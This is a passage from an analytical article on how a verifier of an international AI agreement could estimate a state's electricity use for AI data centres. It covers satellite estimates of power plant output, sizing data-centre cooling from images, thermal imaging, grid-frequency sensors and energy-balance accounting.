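American openness also helps mostly with large sites. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025, and Epoch warns that the catalogue could miss many sites below 100 MW. A Chinese verifier looking for a 10 MW site in American public records would not be much better off than an American verifier looking for one in China.

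### Whether a government could close an open system

Electricity markets have not stopped governments from restricting access to electricity data. Russia has had a wholesale market with private generators since the 2000s, but its government banned the publication of consumption figures. Ukraine's energy regulator allowed companies to withhold grid data within weeks of the 2022 invasion. After the attacks of September 2001, US federal regulators removed detailed documents about energy infrastructure from public access. A government that wanted to do the same under an AI agreement could easily cite a security threat.

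Even if a government stops publishing electricity data, generators and retailers still keep the records because they have to pay each other. These companies have opposed interests, so to falsify a national total, the government would have to bring all of them into the secret or compensate them for their losses. Stopping publication is easier, but everyone can see it happen, and if the agreement includes a duty to publish, stopping is itself grounds for an inspection.

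This reply is much weaker for a single site. A government that wanted to conceal one data centre would leave the market open and ask one customer and one wires company to keep quiet. As long as the generators were paid, no rival would have a financial reason to complain. The remaining risk would come from people outside the market, such as planners, neighbours and reporters.

When The Salt Lake Tribune asked the city of Bluffdale, Utah, for water records from the National Security Agency's data centre there, the agency objected that outsiders could use them to work out the site's computing power. In 2014 a state records committee ordered the city to release them. The site was never a secret, so the case is weak evidence on whether reporters would have found a hidden one. But it shows that a state committee could order the release of the kind of data a verifier would want over an intelligence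 agency's objection, and it is hard to imagine a county office in Ningxia doing so.

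## Estimating power plant output from satellites

A verifier that cannot get records from a county office in Ningxia can still observe the province's power stations, which satellites photograph every day. A working coal plant is easy to spot because it gives off heat, carbon dioxide and often a large white cloud of water vapour. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (Couture, Alvara and colleagues, 2024) describes how to estimate a plant's electricity output from that cloud. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual facilities, uses this method. The method is meant to estimate carbon dioxide emissions, but as an intermediate step it estimates electricity output, which is the figure a verifier needs.

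### From a vapour plume to megawatts

Couture and colleagues first built a list of plants with Global Energy Monitor, a research group that catalogues energy projects. They merged several databases, each missing something such as the newest plants or the type of cooling, and checked every plant's position against aerial images. They then marked by hand the natural-draught cooling towers, tall concrete structures with a narrow waist, and the chimneys with wet scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust gas and leave it saturated with water. Both give off white plumes of water vapour, which are a better guide than smoke because an efficient plant with good pollution controls emits little smoke that a camera can pick up.

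The images come from three satellite systems. PlanetScope, a commercial fleet of about 130 small satellites, takes daily pictures at a resolution of 3 metres. Europe's two Sentinel-2 satellites return every five days at 10 metres, and the American Landsat 8 every 16 days at 30 metres. The team filtered out cloudy images leniently, because software easily misclassifies a large plume as a cloud.

Next, software cuts out a small patch around each tower or chimney and measures the plume. Some of the models subtract a typical view of the same spot, made from 32 other images, so that a white roof doesn't count as vapour. They then use simple statistics, such as the patch's average brightness. Other models are neural networks that pick out plumes from the image itself. From each image, the models predict whether the plant is running, which the team defined as producing more than 5% of its capacity,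 and its capacity factor at that moment.

A single image records only one moment, so a second set of models combines these predictions into an average capacity factor for the past 30 days. These models also use older images, going back 180 days for cooling towers and a year for chimneys, which helps when the last month was cloudy. If a plant has both structures, the tower estimate counts twice as much as the chimney estimate because tower plumes are larger and the estimates from them have smaller errors.

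The last step is to multiply the capacity factor by the plant's capacity. A 1 GW plant with an estimated capacity factor of 0.6 produced 600 MW on average, or 0.43 TWh over the 30 days.

### How large the errors are

To train the models, the team needed to know each plant's output at the hour of each image, so it used plants in the United States, Europe and Australia, where hourly figures are public. The training plants all had at least 500 MW of capacity and burned mostly coal. The team had roughly 76,000 images of the 74 plants with cooling towers and roughly 96,000 of the 99 plants with scrubbers, with some images in both sets.

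The table shows how the models did on plants that were not used in training, which is the result that matters most to a verifier. Error is measured as root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. This measure gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Test on plants outside the training set | Number of plants | Error as a share of capacity | Error for a 1 GW plant |
|---|---|---|---|
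| One image, cooling towers | 42 | 0.22–0.27 | 220–270 MW |
| One image, chimneys | 3 | 0.39–0.52 | 390–520 MW |
| 30-day average, cooling towers | 104 | 0.20 | 200 MW |
| 30-day average, chimneys | 4 | 0.32 | 320 MW |
| Full year, India | 50 | 0.14 | 140 MW |
| Full year, Türkiye | 8 | 0.24 | 240 MW |

The poor single-image result for chimneys comes from three plants, all in Türkiye. On average, the models' estimates for these plants were too low by the equivalent of 300 to 410 MW for a 1 GW plant. The preprint of the paper suggests this may be because the three plants ran at about 80% of capacity, while the plants with scrubbers in the training data averaged 40 to 50%. Three plants are too few to establish how well the method works on chimneys, but the results so far don't justify relying on it for them.

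Some of the accuracy in the other tests comes from knowing what an average plant does. Assuming the training average for every plant with a cooling tower, without using the images, would have given a 30-day error of about 0.27. Using the images reduced it to 0.20. For European plants outside the training set, the satellite estimate of annual generation was slightly worse than a guess from the national average for each fuel (an error of 1.39 TWh against 1.27 TWh). This comparison somewhat understates how useful the satellite estimate would be to a verifier who doubts official statistics, because the national averages come from those statistics.

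The models are better at detecting whether a plant is running at all. On a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting "on" scores 0.5, the models that used PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 images scored 0.93 to 0.96 for cooling towers in the training countries. At unfamiliar plants, the score fell to between 0.74 and 0.78.

### When the plume misleads

All three satellite systems pass over in the morning, at around 11 a.m. local time on average. The models have therefore learned how output at that hour relates to the monthly average, mostly from American and European plants, which make up 93% of the training set. This relationship may differ elsewhere. China has a lot of solar power, so its coal plants probably run lower in the late morning than in the evening, and the models would underestimate their output. The satellites also take no pictures of the plants at night, when AI data centres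 continue to draw power.

The models also tend to predict mid-range capacity factors and to underestimate the output of plants that run near full power. For the seven Australian training plants, which ran closer to full power than the rest, the annual capacity factor estimate was too low by 0.12, or 120 MW for a 1 GW plant. This is a problem for verification because a plant that mainly supplied round-the-clock computing would also run near full power.

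Water vapour stays invisible in hot or dry air, so a plant can run without a visible plume. Chimney plumes fade first. The team dropped every chimney image taken at 32°C or above, and applied stricter humidity limits at 14°C and 24°C. A plant in a hot region can go weeks in summer without a usable image.

Some plants never have a plume because they cool their steam with air, or with water from a river or the sea, and so need no wet cooling tower. Air cooling is more common in dry regions because it saves water, and the data-centre clusters of Ningxia and Inner Mongolia are in dry regions. Couture and colleagues applied the method to 1,042 plants in 41 countries. These are only 3% of the world's power plants, but most are large, and together they emit about 32% of the carbon dioxide from plants that burn fuel.

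Calibration is the hardest problem for a verifier. China is among the 41 countries, but the team had no official hourly output for Chinese plants to test the models against, so the size of the error there is unknown. The closest available test is India, which publishes daily figures and where the annual error was about the same as in the United States. The host state can't tamper with a calibration from abroad, but the verifier has to trust the American, European and Australian figures and assume that a Chinese plant makes the same plume at the same output. China could reasonably object to an accusation that rests on American data. It could resolve that objection by releasing hourly output for a few plants where inspectors could confirm the figures.

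### Official figures inside independent estimates

*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) describes the coalition's wider dataset. Its annual estimates for power plants have an average error of 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide across 7,163 facilities. At about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for coal, that error equals about 1.4 TWh a year, or a constant output of about 160 MW. Climate TRACE also publishes quickly, and released its September figures on 24 November 2026.

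However, a verifier couldn't use the whole Climate TRACE dataset to check on the host state. The plume models cover only some plants, and Couture and colleagues describe filling the gaps with average capacity factors for each country and fuel. These come from the EIA and from Ember, which bases its Chinese figures on official data. The estimate for a Chinese gas plant with no plume may therefore be the official total in another form. Other datasets also rely on self-reported data. Lancellotti and colleagues reviewed 20 global emissions datasets and found some in every one.

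A newer dataset from Tsinghua University in Beijing, described in *Global near-real-time daily emissions of atmospheric pollutants from power plants* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), could mislead a careless verifier even more, because it appears to provide the daily emissions of more than 10,000 individual plants. It calculates these figures from published generation records from 57 countries, including China and Russia, by dividing each national total among the plants in proportion to capacity. A 1 GW coal plant in a country with 100 GW of coal plants is therefore assigned 1% of the country's coal emissions, even on a day when it stood idle.

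Li and colleagues found that their results closely matched EDGAR, a widely used emissions inventory. The match is weak evidence because EDGAR relies on International Energy Agency data, which come largely from governments. Li and colleagues also recommend their dataset for calibrating satellite estimates. That makes sense for air-quality research, but a verifier who did it would be using the host state's figures to calibrate the estimates meant to check them.

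### Measuring carbon dioxide from orbit

A plant that burns fuel emits carbon dioxide even without a visible plume. The gas absorbs certain wavelengths of sunlight, so a satellite can estimate the amount in the air below it by measuring how much light at those wavelengths is reflected back. The concentration is slightly higher downwind of a large plant than in the surrounding air.

To turn this into an emission rate, an analyst estimates the extra gas in a thin slice across the plume and multiplies by the wind speed. Suppose a slice one metre thick holds 50 kg of extra carbon dioxide and the wind blows at 5 metres per second. Then 250 kg passes every second, or 900 tonnes an hour, about what a 1 GW coal plant emits at full power. A 20% error in the wind speed causes a 20% error in the estimated output.

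Current satellites miss most power plants. *Satellites Underestimate Power Plant CO₂ Emissions by 70%, Study Finds* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Aerospace Information Research Institute, summarises a study of 1,060 American plants by the institute's researchers. They concluded that current satellites capture 29% (±12%) of the plants' total emissions. NASA's two carbon dioxide instruments, OCO-2 and OCO-3, have trouble detecting coal-fired units below 900 MW and gas plants below 600 MW, and 94% of the coal units and 97% of the gas plants are smaller than that. The 70% in the title refers to the plants' combined emissions, not to the error in each reading. The detected emissions come mainly from large plants, and the smaller ones account for much of the shortfall. A verifier therefore can't treat the absence of a signal as a sign that a plant was idle.

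The satellites also observe each plant too rarely. The largest earlier study that Couture and colleagues list had 106 carbon dioxide observations of 78 plants over four years, or about 1.4 per plant. For the same plants and years, Couture and colleagues had an average of 836 ordinary images per plant.

Results from simulations can make the technique look better than it is. Deb and Das (2025), in *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data*, trained a neural network to estimate emissions from maps of carbon dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and wind. The median error was 14% on simulated images of German power plants and their neighbours, but 47% on real satellite data for 71 plants in Saudi Arabia. Part of that gap may come from comparing the results with a university inventory's annual estimates, spread over the days of the year, rather than with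 measurements at the chimney.

The European Union and China are developing better instruments. The EU's CO2M mission will cover fifty times as much land as the NASA instruments, according to Couture and colleagues, and will also measure nitrogen dioxide, which helps analysts trace a plume to its source. They gave 2026 as the launch year for the mission's first two satellites, while the Chinese institute gave 2025. China's TanSat-2 would provide daily global coverage. The institute's researchers expect CO2M to capture 52% of American power plant emissions and TanSat-2 to capture 44%. They calculate that a satellite would need a resolution of half a kilometre, a precision of 0.7 parts per million and daily passes to bring the error in the total below 20%, and neither mission has all three.

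A satellite that carries a laser can measure carbon dioxide without sunlight, so it could help estimate plant output at night and at high latitudes. *Estimation of diurnal emissions of CO2 from thermal power plants* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used data from one such satellite, China's DQ-1. Under an AI agreement, China could use DQ-1 to check American plants, but an American verifier using it to check Chinese plants would again depend on data from the state being checked. Both sides would probably find data from CO2M easier to accept.

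### Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power

Myllyvirta estimates that coal supplied only 53% of China's electricity in May 2024, so a verifier would also need figures for the other sources. Most of them burn nothing, so they leave no exhaust plume.

World Resources Institute's *Estimating Power Plant Generation in the Global Power Plant Database* uses statistical models because most countries don't report output plant by plant. The models predict the annual generation of wind, solar, hydro and gas plants from features such as size and fuel, and from facts about the country. The estimates are sensible for a typical plant, but they can't show that a particular plant produced far more or less than expected for its type.

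For wind and solar, a verifier could count turbines and measure panels in satellite images, then use weather data to estimate the capacity factor, much as Myllyvirta did to repair the official monthly totals. China's fleet is so large that a small error in the capacity factor has a large effect. For the 691 GW of solar panels in his calculation, an error of one percentage point changes the estimate of average output by 6.9 GW. Weather data also don't show how much power grid operators turned away because they had no use for it.

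Hydropower follows from physics. The power of a dam in watts is

efficiency × 1,000 × 9.8 × flow × height,

where 1,000 is the mass of a cubic metre of water in kilograms, 9.8 is the acceleration of gravity, the flow through the turbines is in cubic metres per second, and the height of the drop is in metres. A flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second over a 100-metre drop, at 90% efficiency, gives about 880 MW. Satellites can measure the level of a reservoir fairly well, which gives the height. The flow is harder, and some of the water may go over the spillway without passing through a turbine.

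Nuclear plants are probably the easiest of the four. A reactor usually runs close to full power or not at all, so a verifier mostly needs to know whether it is on. A reactor without a cooling tower releases warm water into the sea or a river, which a satellite with a thermal camera can look for. The verifier still wouldn't know the reactor's exact output, but a 5% error for a 1 GW reactor is only 50 MW, much less than the error for a coal plant.

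### Official readings that satellites have tested

Researchers have already used satellites to check the emissions that Chinese power plants report. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) studied a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide that took effect in July 2014. Plants measure the gas continuously with instruments in their chimneys and send the readings to the authorities. The paper compared these readings with NASA satellite measurements around the same plants. The two broadly agreed where the new limit was less strict, but in the regions with the toughest limit, plants reported large falls in sulphur dioxide that the satellite data did not confirm.

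False readings are one explanation. But the satellite measurements are coarse and include sulphur dioxide from other sources nearby, so they are better for detecting a pattern across many plants than for proving that one plant misreported. The study is still the closest precedent for what a verifier of an AI agreement would attempt, because the readings and the satellite data disagreed where the plants had most to gain from a low figure. But it concerns pollution, not electricity, and a plant can cut its sulphur dioxide by running a scrubber without producing less power.

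In the preprint, Couture and colleagues report incidentally finding a couple of hundred images with visible plumes from plants whose official output at the time was zero. They attributed these mismatches to reporting errors or to the time between the image and the nearest hourly record, and removed the images from the training set. These were a very small share of the images, which is reassuring about the data from the countries used for training. If a country's figures were in doubt, a verifier would keep such images and ask the host state to explain them.

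Emissions figures often disagree with satellite estimates for reasons other than lying. Another study from the Aerospace Information Research Institute found that an older database, CARMA, had underestimated emissions from the huge Tuoketuo coal plant in Inner Mongolia, and that a second database had done the same for an American plant. The institute blamed outdated emission factors and statistical methods. Lancellotti and colleagues mention companies whose disclosed emissions were less than a third of Climate TRACE's estimates. Some of those companies may have underreported, but Climate TRACE also has large errors, so each case would need to be checked.

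### A range for generation, but no list of customers

Errors partly cancel when a verifier adds up estimates for many plants. Suppose 20 coal plants of 1 GW each have an estimated average capacity factor of 0.6, for a combined output of about 12 GW. If each annual estimate is off by 140 MW, as in India, and the errors are independent, the error in the total is 140 MW times the square root of 20, or about 630 MW. A bias that all the plants share does not cancel. The Indian estimates were too low by 0.03 of capacity on average and the Australian ones by 0.12, which for this group would mean underestimating output by 0.6 to 2.4 GW. The true output could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 15 GW.

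This range is wide but useful. If the government reported 8 GW for these plants, that figure would be inconsistent with the satellite estimate. If it left out a single 1 GW data centre, the estimate probably would not reveal the omission, and a 10 MW site is far too small to detect this way.

Comparing the same plants from one year to the next works better than estimating their output once, because any constant bias cancels out. Couture and colleagues likewise think the method is already good enough for relative comparisons. But a rise in output has many possible causes. China's electricity consumption grew 5% in 2025, equivalent to more than 50 GW of new steady load, and most of that growth had nothing to do with AI.

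Satellite estimates of power plant output can provide the supply side of a national energy balance without the host state's permission, which no official series can do. But they cannot show who uses the electricity, because plants feed a shared grid. The plume over a cooling tower looks the same whether the electricity goes to a smelter, a city or an undeclared data centre.

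## Observing a data centre's electricity use from outside

To learn who uses the electricity, a verifier without utility records has to observe the buildings that receive it. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst can count and measure this equipment to estimate the maximum power the building can use.

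### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its catalogue of large AI data centres largely in this way, as its *Methodology* describes. The search usually begins with a tip from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another database. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana.

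In satellite images, cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls and a nearby substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free Sentinel-2 images are good enough to date the construction, but counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm or less. In China, the substation is often inside a building, which makes it harder to identify.

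A statistical model then converts the cooling equipment into power. Epoch AI fitted it to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of each unit. The power of the computing equipment, or IT power, is

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from things like lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by a further ratio gives the peak power of the whole site. Epoch AI normally sets this ratio at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for others.

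At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion of about 4.4 kW of heat removed for every 3 gallons a minute. Cooling capacity lies between the power used by the computing equipment and the power used by the whole site. Given Google's ratio between the two, the building's computing equipment uses 175 to 210 MW.

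Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true value is usually between 71 and 140 MW. Where the team had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of that figure. But the team had tuned the model on those same figures, so it is probably less accurate on new sites. In principle, the error could reach a factor of two, because the heat a cooling unit removes depends on how its operator runs it.

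### What a closed state would not supply

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Epoch AI uses these documents to find sites, forecast their growth and check the cooling model. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page on one site, draws on regulatory filings as well as images and the model. The table shows which parts of the method a verifier could still use in a state that published no such documents.

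| Step | What Epoch AI uses | What a verifier would have in a closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | News, company statements, permits, images | Images, leaks, intelligence |
| Size the cooling | Images and manufacturers' specifications | The same |
| Check the result | Permits, utility statements, chip counts | Other features in the images, such as substations |
| Identify the chips | Sales and ownership records | Estimates of what the country could buy or make |

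If a state withheld its electricity data, a verifier could still estimate the power of a known site, but would mostly lose the means of finding the site and noticing mistakes. Independent checks matter a good deal. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which they recognised as absurd for a building of that size. A verifier without documents could also have caught that mistake, but might have found an error of 50% plausible.

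The catalogue has grown quickly from the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 15% in November 2025. That suggests much of the earlier gap consisted of sites that could be found but had not yet been catalogued. However, the 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, so a verifier could not work out how much computing is hidden by subtracting the catalogue from world chip sales. Most of the sites are still in the United States, where companies announce their projects and file permits, so the coverage figure is weak evidence about how many sites the same researchers would find in Ningxia.

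### Company claims against the images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tried this kind of analysis on two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, so the test is not fully independent of it.

In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. An image from the day before showed disturbed soil and the outline of the site, so the claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel still looked incomplete. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but more likely it was exaggerating its progress. A state with an undeclared site would instead want to understate what it was building. Dated images would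 help expose either kind of false statement, provided that the verifier already knew where to look.

The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where Epoch AI's cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published expectation was 300 MW. The substations gave a more precise estimate. The local utility had marked one as 150 MW on a public map, and the author inferred that another of roughly the same size could also supply about 150 MW, which the utility's own announcement supported. The better estimate therefore relied on information from the utility, the source a verifier would be trying to do without.

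Overhead images were more useful for counting gas turbines at Colossus. The company had permits for 15, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. Grid records don't include this on-site generation. A foreign verifier would usually need permission for a flight, but satellite images can also show turbines of this size.

The Federation of American Scientists cautions that these methods estimate capacity, not consumption, since a photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning. Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment on the outside. Epoch AI says its model cannot yet estimate the capacity of Amazon's standard design, which may house tens of thousands of chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

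Floor area gives a cruder estimate for such buildings. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used it to predict power capacity where no figure was available, after checking the buildings against aerial images and map outlines. However, power per square metre varies widely. Ajman's announced 100 MW over 100,000 square metres is 1 kW per square metre, while the 10 MW facility that Koopmanschap and Barten describe fits into about 2,000 square metres, or about 5 kW per square metre. Applying the Ajman ratio to that facility would give an estimate of about 2 MW rather than 10 MW.

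### Looking for sites that nobody has reported

Computers can search far more images than people can. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in a small sample. It missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, the smallest size the classifier can detect could be anywhere in that range or, with so few sites, somewhat outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they based their 10 MW threshold for satellite detection on this analysis alone.

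A limit near 10 MW makes physical sense. Large cooling towers become economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place on a small building because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and ordinary air conditioning is enough for a 0.1 MW site.

Clymer's detection rate leaves out false alarms, which matter more as the search area grows. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compared general-purpose satellite image models on several types of infrastructure, using a score that combines the share of real sites found with the share of alarms that are correct. For data centres, the best model scored 0.51 and a baseline with random features scored 0.29. A model that found half the data centres and was wrong in half its alarms would score 0.5. A system built for the task could well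 do better, because this test trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, but the best score is far from the perfect result in Clymer's sample.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for a government. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for commercial images from about 15 dollars per square kilometre to several hundred. Ningxia covers roughly 66,000 square kilometres, so one complete set at the lowest price would cost about 1 million dollars, though the most detailed images would cost much more. It is harder to rule out thousands of factories and warehouses. According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because even the large buildings can be too generic. Scher and Thiergart add that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Baker and colleagues therefore expect images to help most when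 combined with inspections of suspect sites.

### What thermal images add

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which increases with their temperature. Unlike an ordinary camera, it does not need reflected sunlight, so it can also work at night. The sensor sold by SatVu, a British company, uses wavelengths of 3.7 to 5 micrometres at night and a narrower band by day. Each pixel covers an area of ground at least 3.5 metres across, and one scene covers about 16 square kilometres.

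At that resolution, one of the Omaha fans would fill only a few pixels, and the small fans on an air-cooled chiller would blur together. An analyst would therefore still count the equipment in an ordinary photograph and use the thermal image to see which units were warm. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said that it distinguished active chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones. The photographs of Colossus could not show which equipment was active.

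SatVu was advertising its product, though, and it gave no estimate in megawatts. It also described the Rockdale image as near-real-time, but the image was probably about two years old when it came out. The company's first satellite, HotSat-1, stopped working in December 2023, according to the European Space Agency, and the second was launched only in March 2026. ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* reports a more relevant example from the new satellite, whose image of a Cuban refinery showed activity before anyone had publicly acknowledged that the plant had restarted.

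Suppose photographs of a declared site show enough cooling for 200 MW, and half the cooling units are cold in every thermal image taken over several weeks. The site is probably running well below 200 MW, but not necessarily at 100 MW, because warm units may be running at part load, and sun and wind also affect surface temperatures. A verifier could narrow the range of possible loads by calibrating the images at a few sites with trusted meters.

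Scher and Thiergart also suggest looking at how temperature changes over a day. A data centre that runs constantly may stay within a narrow range, while an office building warms up in the morning and cools in the evening. This comparison would eliminate many false leads, but not smelters or cryptocurrency mines, such as the Rockdale site. Thermal images are also much better for checking a particular site than for searching a region, since covering Ningxia once would take more than 4,000 scenes.

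### What a wall socket records

All the generators on a connected alternating-current grid turn in step, at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in China and Europe. They speed up when a large load suddenly switches off, because they briefly have too much power to deliver, and slow down when one switches on. This changes the frequency at every socket on the grid, so a cheap sensor in one building can record an event hundreds of kilometres away.

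Researchers at the University of Tennessee run a network of such sensors. In *Frequency Observations and Statistic Analysis of Worldwide Main Power Grids Using FNET/GridEye* (2019), Deng, Li and colleagues counted 297 of them in 31 countries, each sending ten readings a second with a satellite time stamp. They analysed 13 grids, none of them Chinese. Since frequency is nearly the same throughout a grid, a foreign government could in principle measure a country's grid frequency from a socket in its embassy there.

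The size of a frequency change is roughly

frequency change = power change ÷ frequency response,

where the frequency response is the number of megawatts it takes to move the grid's frequency by a given amount. The table works this out for a sudden 100 MW change on the eastern North American grid. The highest and lowest values come from NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025); NERC is the body that sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. The middle value comes from NERC's *Incident Review* of the July 2024 disturbance in Virginia, when data centres dropped about 1,500 MW of load and frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz. It assumes that frequency was exactly 60 Hz beforehand. One millihertz (mHz) is a thousandth of a hertz.

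| Basis | Frequency response (MW per 0.1 Hz) | Effect of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum response that NERC requires | 923 | 10.8 mHz |
| Response in the July 2024 event | about 3,200 | 3.1 mHz |
| Total of operators' control settings | 4,714 | 2.1 mHz |

The sensors can detect a 3 mHz change, but frequency on this grid normally varies by about 10 to 20 mHz as supply and demand shift, and Deng and colleagues found it the steadiest of their 13 grids. A sharp step is easier to detect than a slow drift of the same size, but generators and factories also cause 100 MW steps. A sudden 1 GW change would be obvious because it would shift the frequency by about 30 mHz. Even then, the conversion to megawatts is inexact because the response varies with the season and with the frequency at the start of the event, according to a presentation published by NASPI (2016), a North American group that works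 on grid measurement.

A constant load stops affecting grid frequency after the first few minutes. Frequency reflects the mismatch between supply and demand, and power plants adjust until the mismatch is gone. In the 2024 event, frequency returned to 60.0 Hz within about four minutes, although about 1,260 MW of data-centre load stayed off the grid for hours. Data centres also usually come into service in stages over months or years, so a verifier who monitored the grid throughout might never record a step as large as the finished site's load.

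Grid faults provide a better opportunity, because many data centres disconnect simultaneously when the voltage dips. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a power line failed in northern Virginia. Demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW as data centres switched to their own generators (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*). Ting Labs, a private company with 1.4 million sensors, recorded the disturbance across the whole eastern grid. Its chief executive placed the centre of the disturbance in northern Virginia that day, while the cause was still unknown (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*).

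A verifier with enough sensors in a host state could use a grid fault as an accidental test of how much voltage-sensitive load a region has. If several gigawatts of load disconnected in a province with few declared data centres, the verifier would have reason to ask for an explanation. The drop would not prove that undeclared data centres existed, because NERC has seen similar reactions from cryptocurrency mines and from oil and gas equipment, and it identified the load that disconnected in 2024 by talking to the data centres' owners. Locating the event also takes many sensors, which a foreign government could hardly install in China without permission. These disconnections may also become rarer. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* cites two losses of data-centre load above 1 GW in 2025, but PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) describes a plan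 to make large computing loads stay connected during such faults.

### Where outside estimates can replace utility records

At a known site of 10 MW or more with visible cooling, an estimate from images can substitute for the utility's record of the customer's size. It cannot replace the monthly bill, although thermal images could show whether most of the site is running. If a site declared 50 MW and the images showed cooling for 200 MW, the verifier would have good grounds to challenge the declaration without any meter readings.

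Smaller discrepancies would justify asking questions, but not alleging a violation. If Epoch AI's error rate held abroad, and its errors were as likely to be high as low, about five of every 50 honestly declared sites would appear at least 40% larger than declared. A verifier that treated every such result as a violation would make about five false accusations.

No outside method replaces the utility's customer list for finding undeclared sites. Images can give inspectors addresses to visit, mostly of large buildings, and frequency sensors might give them a region and a time. Even if a search of the whole territory found nothing, that would not prove that the state had no undeclared sites.

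## Checking energy accounts against one another

A verifier who cannot get the utility's customer list from satellites or sensors can still compare the figures the host state supplies. A data centre's electricity comes from a power plant, which usually burns fuel sold by a mine or foreign supplier and carried by rail or ship. Each of these businesses keeps accounts. A state that lowers one figure to hide an undeclared site must also change the others to keep them consistent.

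### The electricity balance

For any country or region, over any period,

generation + imports = consumption + losses + exports.

Almost no electricity is stored, apart from what batteries and pumped-storage dams hold for a few hours, so the two sides of the account are equal over a year. The published figures for the two sides rarely match because different people measure the different terms, and the difference is called the statistical discrepancy.

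The UN Statistics Division's *International Recommendations for Energy Statistics* sets out a standard layout for an energy balance, with supply at the top, the conversion of fuels into electricity and the losses in the middle, and final consumption at the bottom. The discrepancy between supply and use has its own row, and compilers should investigate a large one because it means that some of the data are wrong or missing. The division's *Energy Statistics Compilers' Manual* treats the size of the discrepancy as an indicator of accuracy. This is sensible for a compiler who wants correct totals, but a verifier cannot take a small discrepancy as a sign of accuracy, since a government that had adjusted its figures would also try to keep the discrepancy small.

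According to the Fujian Bureau of Statistics' *Electricity Balance Sheet*, Fujian province generated 293.121 TWh in 2021, sent 10.069 TWh to other provinces and received 0.615 TWh. That leaves 283.667 TWh, which is exactly the bureau's figure for consumption. The consumption figure must therefore include losses, because nothing is left over for them.

The two sides agree to the nearest gigawatt-hour, equivalent to a steady load of about 0.1 MW. If two offices had measured them separately, each with an error of 0.5%, the results would typically differ by about 2 TWh and match this closely only about once in 5,000 years. The bureau almost certainly calculated one side from the other. Statisticians often do this honestly when a term is hard to measure, but it means a verifier can't test one side against the other.

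### What one gigawatt adds to other accounts

Suppose a 1 GW site runs at full power all year on electricity from coal. The table lists roughly what the site would add to other energy accounts, ignoring losses between the power plant and the site.

| Account | Added in one year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 8.76 TWh | Full power throughout |
| Fuel burned at power plants | 2.6 million tonnes of standard coal | 300 grams per kWh |
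| Coal mined or imported | 3.7 million tonnes of raw coal | 0.714 tonnes of standard coal per tonne |
| Rail freight | About 370 trains | 10,000 tonnes per train |
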